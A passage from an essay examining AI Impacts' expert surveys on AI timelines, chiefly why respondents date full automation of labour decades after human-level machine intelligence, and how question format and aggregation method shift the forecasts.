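Later forecasts about mathematics did much worse. The 2023 survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". On Grace and colleagues' chart of aggregate dates, this task comes just after HLMI, so its 50% date was about 2047 or later. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the median estimate in the December 2024 survey at about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved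 hundreds of other important open problems. Todd's "median estimate" could be either kind of median, but both would have been far too late.

Early arrivals favor the mean curve, because it usually gives near dates a higher probability. In the fixed-years format, the mean probability of HLMI within 10 years was 18% and the median was 10%. If HLMI arrives by 2033, the squared errors will be 0.67 for the mean and 0.81 for the median. If it doesn't, they will be 0.03 and 0.01.

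The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar case on its own panel. Its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. The most optimistic quarter of the panel's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had expected at least 60% by 2030, but the median did not show their view.

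The evidence for the mean is still weak. The mathematical results came in a single wave, so they are closer to one surprise than to hundreds of independent tests. A fair comparison would score both curves on every ESPAI milestone, including those that AI was expected to reach by now but hasn't. The survey data and Adamczewski's code are public, so other researchers could do this.

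## Why "all tasks" and "all occupations" get different dates

HLMI and FAOL are so closely related that FAOL apparently can't come second. The argument has two premises:

1. Doing an occupation is a task or a set of tasks.
2. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

If both are true, machines that qualify as HLMI can also do every occupation, so FAOL arrives before HLMI or at the same time. A consistent forecaster must therefore satisfy this rule for every year t:

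P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

If everyone followed the rule, the mean and median curves would follow it too, so the method of combining forecasts can't cause the violation. Grace (2017) pointed out in *Some survey results!* that FAOL is "logically required to be before HLMI" but that respondents put it much later. The 50% date for FAOL was later than the one for HLMI by 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. The 10% date for FAOL was also later, by 10 to 21 years.

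Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random to large groups. In the 2023 fixed-years format, respondents gave HLMI an average probability of 35% within 20 years and FAOL 12%. Even if individual answers varied very widely, random assignment would rarely produce a difference of more than about four percentage points between groups of this size.

The raw answers show the same gap, so curve fitting isn't the cause either. The table gives the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format, in years after each survey. The 2016 figures come from Grace and the 2023 figures from Adamczewski.

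| Probability | HLMI, 2016 | FAOL, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| 50% | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |

The HLMI and FAOL groups' median answers for a 50% chance were 50 years apart in both surveys. In 2023, at least 85% of the HLMI group gave 50 years or less, while at least half of the FAOL group gave 70 years or more. The groups also differed in the fixed-years format, where the 2016 median probability within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

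Even a single occupation can produce the contradiction. On Grace and colleagues' chart of the 2023 results, the 50% dates for surgeon and AI researcher both come after the date for HLMI. In 2016, the date for AI researcher was 80 to 124 years away, depending on where respondents had studied, compared with 45 years for HLMI. The respondents were AI researchers, and they expected their own job to be automated later than another random group expected every task to be automated. So the gap can't depend only on some obscure job that respondents expect machines to do last.

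### Did the two groups answer different questions?

The dates would be consistent if respondents understood the questions in ways that make the answers not directly comparable. For example, only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. If FAOL respondents allowed for wars, bans or economic collapse, their later dates would not conflict with the HLMI dates, even if both premises are true.

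But for disruption alone to explain the gap, it would have to prevent about two-thirds of the arrivals that respondents otherwise expected within a decade. In the fixed-years format in 2023, the average probability within 10 years was 18% for HLMI and 6% for FAOL. FAOL's probability is lower by about the same proportion at 20 years, although the risk of disruption should grow over time. FAOL respondents also never saw the HLMI instruction, so nothing prompted them to notice that it was missing. The clause may account for a few years of the gap, but probably not for decades.

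People may also have read "full automation of labor" as a description of the economy and estimated when machines would actually replace workers. Regulation, cost or customers' preference for humans could then put the two milestones decades apart. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest this reading based on their experience testing the questions. In these tests, AI Impacts has people take the survey while saying aloud what they think the questions mean.

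But the questionnaire's instructions count against this reading. In the 2022 version, AI Impacts tells both groups to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and repeats the reminder for FAOL respondents in the fixed-probabilities format. The order of the occupations' dates doesn't fit this reading well either. Truck driving has safety regulators and a large workforce that might resist automation, but its 50% date in 2023 was only about 12 years away. AI researcher had the latest date of the four occupations, even though AI companies could start using automated researchers with far fewer obstacles.

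In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to go largely unused for generations. For two of those generations, machines would be able to do AI research better and more cheaply than the humans still employed to do it. This is a strange prediction to attribute to the typical AI researcher, though some respondents may believe it.

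The disruption and adoption explanations are compatible with premise 1. Other explanations reject it because respondents may read "task" more narrowly than AI Impacts intended. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may include physical work when they think about occupations but not tasks. HLMI would then require only mental work, while FAOL would also require robots that can do physical work.

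The difficulty of automating physical work can't be the main explanation for the different dates, because respondents gave AI researcher a later date than the more physical jobs of truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, respondents most often chose computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by life, physical and social science (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49).

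A more promising idea is that people think of a task as something short and well specified. Writing a paper on a given question is a task in this sense, but a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth years of work. In 2023, the 50% date for conducting a machine learning study and writing it up was 19 years away, which was earlier than the date for HLMI. The date for the occupation of AI researcher was later than HLMI. Grace also expects narrow tasks to come much earlier than occupations with similar names. She warned readers of the 2016 results not to conclude that AI research is harder than math research, because the survey had asked about AI research as an occupation and math research as a task.

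This doesn't refute premise 1 by itself, because choosing a research question could be another task, and HLMI requires machines to do every task. The premise fails only if some part of a job isn't a task. AI Impacts clearly used "task" broadly, because its definition of FAOL refers to an occupation as "the task" that machines carry out. But respondents in the HLMI group never saw that definition. If they were thinking only of well-specified tasks, their 2047 date is for something less than human-level AI.

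### The effect of earlier questions

The dates could also differ even if everyone understood the questions as intended. The gap would then be a framing effect, and the most obvious source is the questions before FAOL. Those cover four specific occupations and one that respondents expect to be among the last to be automated.

These questions could push the FAOL date later in two ways. First, specific jobs bring specific obstacles to mind, whereas people can answer a question about "every task" without thinking of any hard cases. Second, the earlier answers set a minimum, since someone who has just given 80 years for the last occupation can't consistently give fewer than 80 for all of them, and may add a few more. Grace described the 2016 result in terms of the first effect, writing that "asking people about specific jobs massively changes HLMI forecasts".

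The minimum can't explain the whole difference, because the date for AI researcher is already later than the date for HLMI, and respondents to the 2022 questionnaire give the AI researcher date before they are asked about the last occupation. Thinking about a specific job therefore seems to matter more than the pressure to keep raising the number, unless respondents take "occupation" to cover more than "task".

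The HLMI group may have had the opposite experience if they first considered narrow tasks, most of which AI seemed close to doing. In 2023, each respondent estimated dates for four of 39 such tasks, and the 50% date was within ten years for 33 of the 39. But this can't explain the gap in the earlier surveys. In 2022, the HLMI question was on page 1 of 7 and the narrow tasks were on page 5, and Grace and colleagues list a similar order for 2016. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, so some respondents may have seen the tasks first that year. If so, there is no sign that this widened the gap, which was smaller in 2023 than in either earlier survey.

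Many respondents may also have had no settled view. Only 7.6% of those asked in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something similar would be developed. In the 2016 results for respondents who had studied in Asia, the date for automating AI researchers was 109 years away, but the date for automating all occupations, including AI researchers, was only 104 years away. This contradiction is weak evidence, because the group was small and both dates depend heavily on fitted curves, but it fits with people answering each question quickly and separately.

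Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." Their journal paper drops the preprint's suggestions about physical work and adoption but keeps the disruption clause and the earlier questions about occupations. It adds that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the argument assumes.

The evidence best supports a mixture of two explanations, that respondents read "task" narrowly and that thinking about specific jobs affected their answers. Both explain why the date for AI researcher is so late, and the survey can't separate them because everyone who was asked about all occupations had first considered specific ones. AI Impacts could separate them by randomly assigning respondents to four groups. Two groups would be asked about tasks and two about occupations, and one group in each pair would consider specific jobs first.

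A simpler test is to ask the same people about both HLMI and FAOL. Half should get HLMI first and half FAOL, because people may adjust their second answer to fit their first. If most of them still put FAOL decades later, they probably see a real difference between the milestones. If the gap disappears, a framing effect is more likely.

Researchers could also use the existing data to check whether people who happened to get harder narrow tasks gave later dates for HLMI, though this would only work for respondents who saw the tasks first. Grace and colleagues' journal paper reports neither test. The questionnaire also has optional boxes for comments on how respondents interpreted each question, and reading these systematically might show directly what they took "task" to mean.

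### One question in two formats

The answer format shows a framing effect more cleanly, because the milestone and its definition stay the same. In 2023, half the sample estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, and their median answer was 20 years. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. If the format made no difference, the second median would have been about 50%.

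The effect also appears for milestones that are easier to define. For the occupation of retail salesperson, the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance within 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, Adamczewski found that 20 years was the 85th percentile of the answers for a 50% chance, so only a small minority gave a longer time. People outside AI research show the effect too. Grace saw the same pattern for most of the milestones when her team tested them on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

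On the mean curves, changing only the format doubles the expected time to HLMI, from 17 years to 34. Asking about FAOL instead of HLMI almost quadruples the expected time, from 24 years to 93. This makes it more plausible that framing causes much of the HLMI–FAOL gap, but it doesn't show that framing can cause all of it.

The longest fixed period for HLMI is 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in the first survey. Grace and colleagues kept the 40-year period so that later surveys would be comparable. If anything, this makes the gap between HLMI and FAOL look smaller. The median probability was 50% for HLMI within 40 years, but only 10% for FAOL within 50 years.

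The format effect distorts comparisons over time only slightly, because each survey used both formats. Even the longer of the two HLMI estimates in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

### Should the answers be pooled?

AI Impacts combines answers from the two question formats with equal weight but reports HLMI and FAOL separately. Adamczewski considers this inconsistent. He argues that if sensitivity to framing were a reason to keep answers apart, AI Impacts should also publish separate headline dates for the two formats.

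There is a principled reason to treat the two formats differently from HLMI and FAOL. Grace and colleagues describe the formats as logically equivalent apart from the points they sample, so averaging them combines two imperfect measurements of the same thing. HLMI and FAOL measure the same thing only if respondents accept premise 1 and interpret both questions as intended. AI Impacts' practice is therefore reasonable if the gap between HLMI and FAOL comes from different interpretations, and hard to defend if the gap is purely a framing effect. Grace has leaned toward the framing explanation. When she announced the 2022 results, she wrote that the headline HLMI figure "biasedly" left out the answers about FAOL (Grace 2022).

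Adamczewski's practical argument is that most people will remember only one date, and that if AI Impacts publishes two, readers can choose the one they prefer. He checked the first 20 Google Scholar results citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The press also gives only the HLMI date, as in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

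Seven articles are a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. If the writers of the six that gave one date had each tossed a coin to pick it, the chance of all six picking HLMI would have been 1 in 64. However, the pattern doesn't confirm Adamczewski's fear that readers choose the date that suits their preconceptions, because we would then expect some skeptics to have cited 2116 alone. The writers may have chosen HLMI because it comes first in the abstract, is based on more respondents, or sounds more like the "human-level AI" they were writing about.

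His solution is to pool the answers to both questions before combining them, which gives the 50% date of 2073. AI Impacts had assigned more people to HLMI than to FAOL, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. In the fixed-years format, the pooled average probability within 20 years is about 24% with equal weights. If he had instead counted each respondent once, it would be about 28%, because HLMI would have had more than two-thirds of the weight.

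The main objection is that the pooled date may not answer either question. If HLMI respondents were thinking of well-specified tasks and FAOL respondents of whole jobs, the date of 2073 would be 26 years too late for the first group and about 40 years too early for the second. It would also hide how strongly the answers depend on which question is asked. Adamczewski agrees that the separate results should remain available, and has only "moderate" confidence that pooling is an improvement.

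Until someone finds out why the dates differ, it is safer to report both with their definitions than to pool them. Reporting both may not stop selective citation, though, because six of the seven articles used only one date even though the preprint's abstract gives both.
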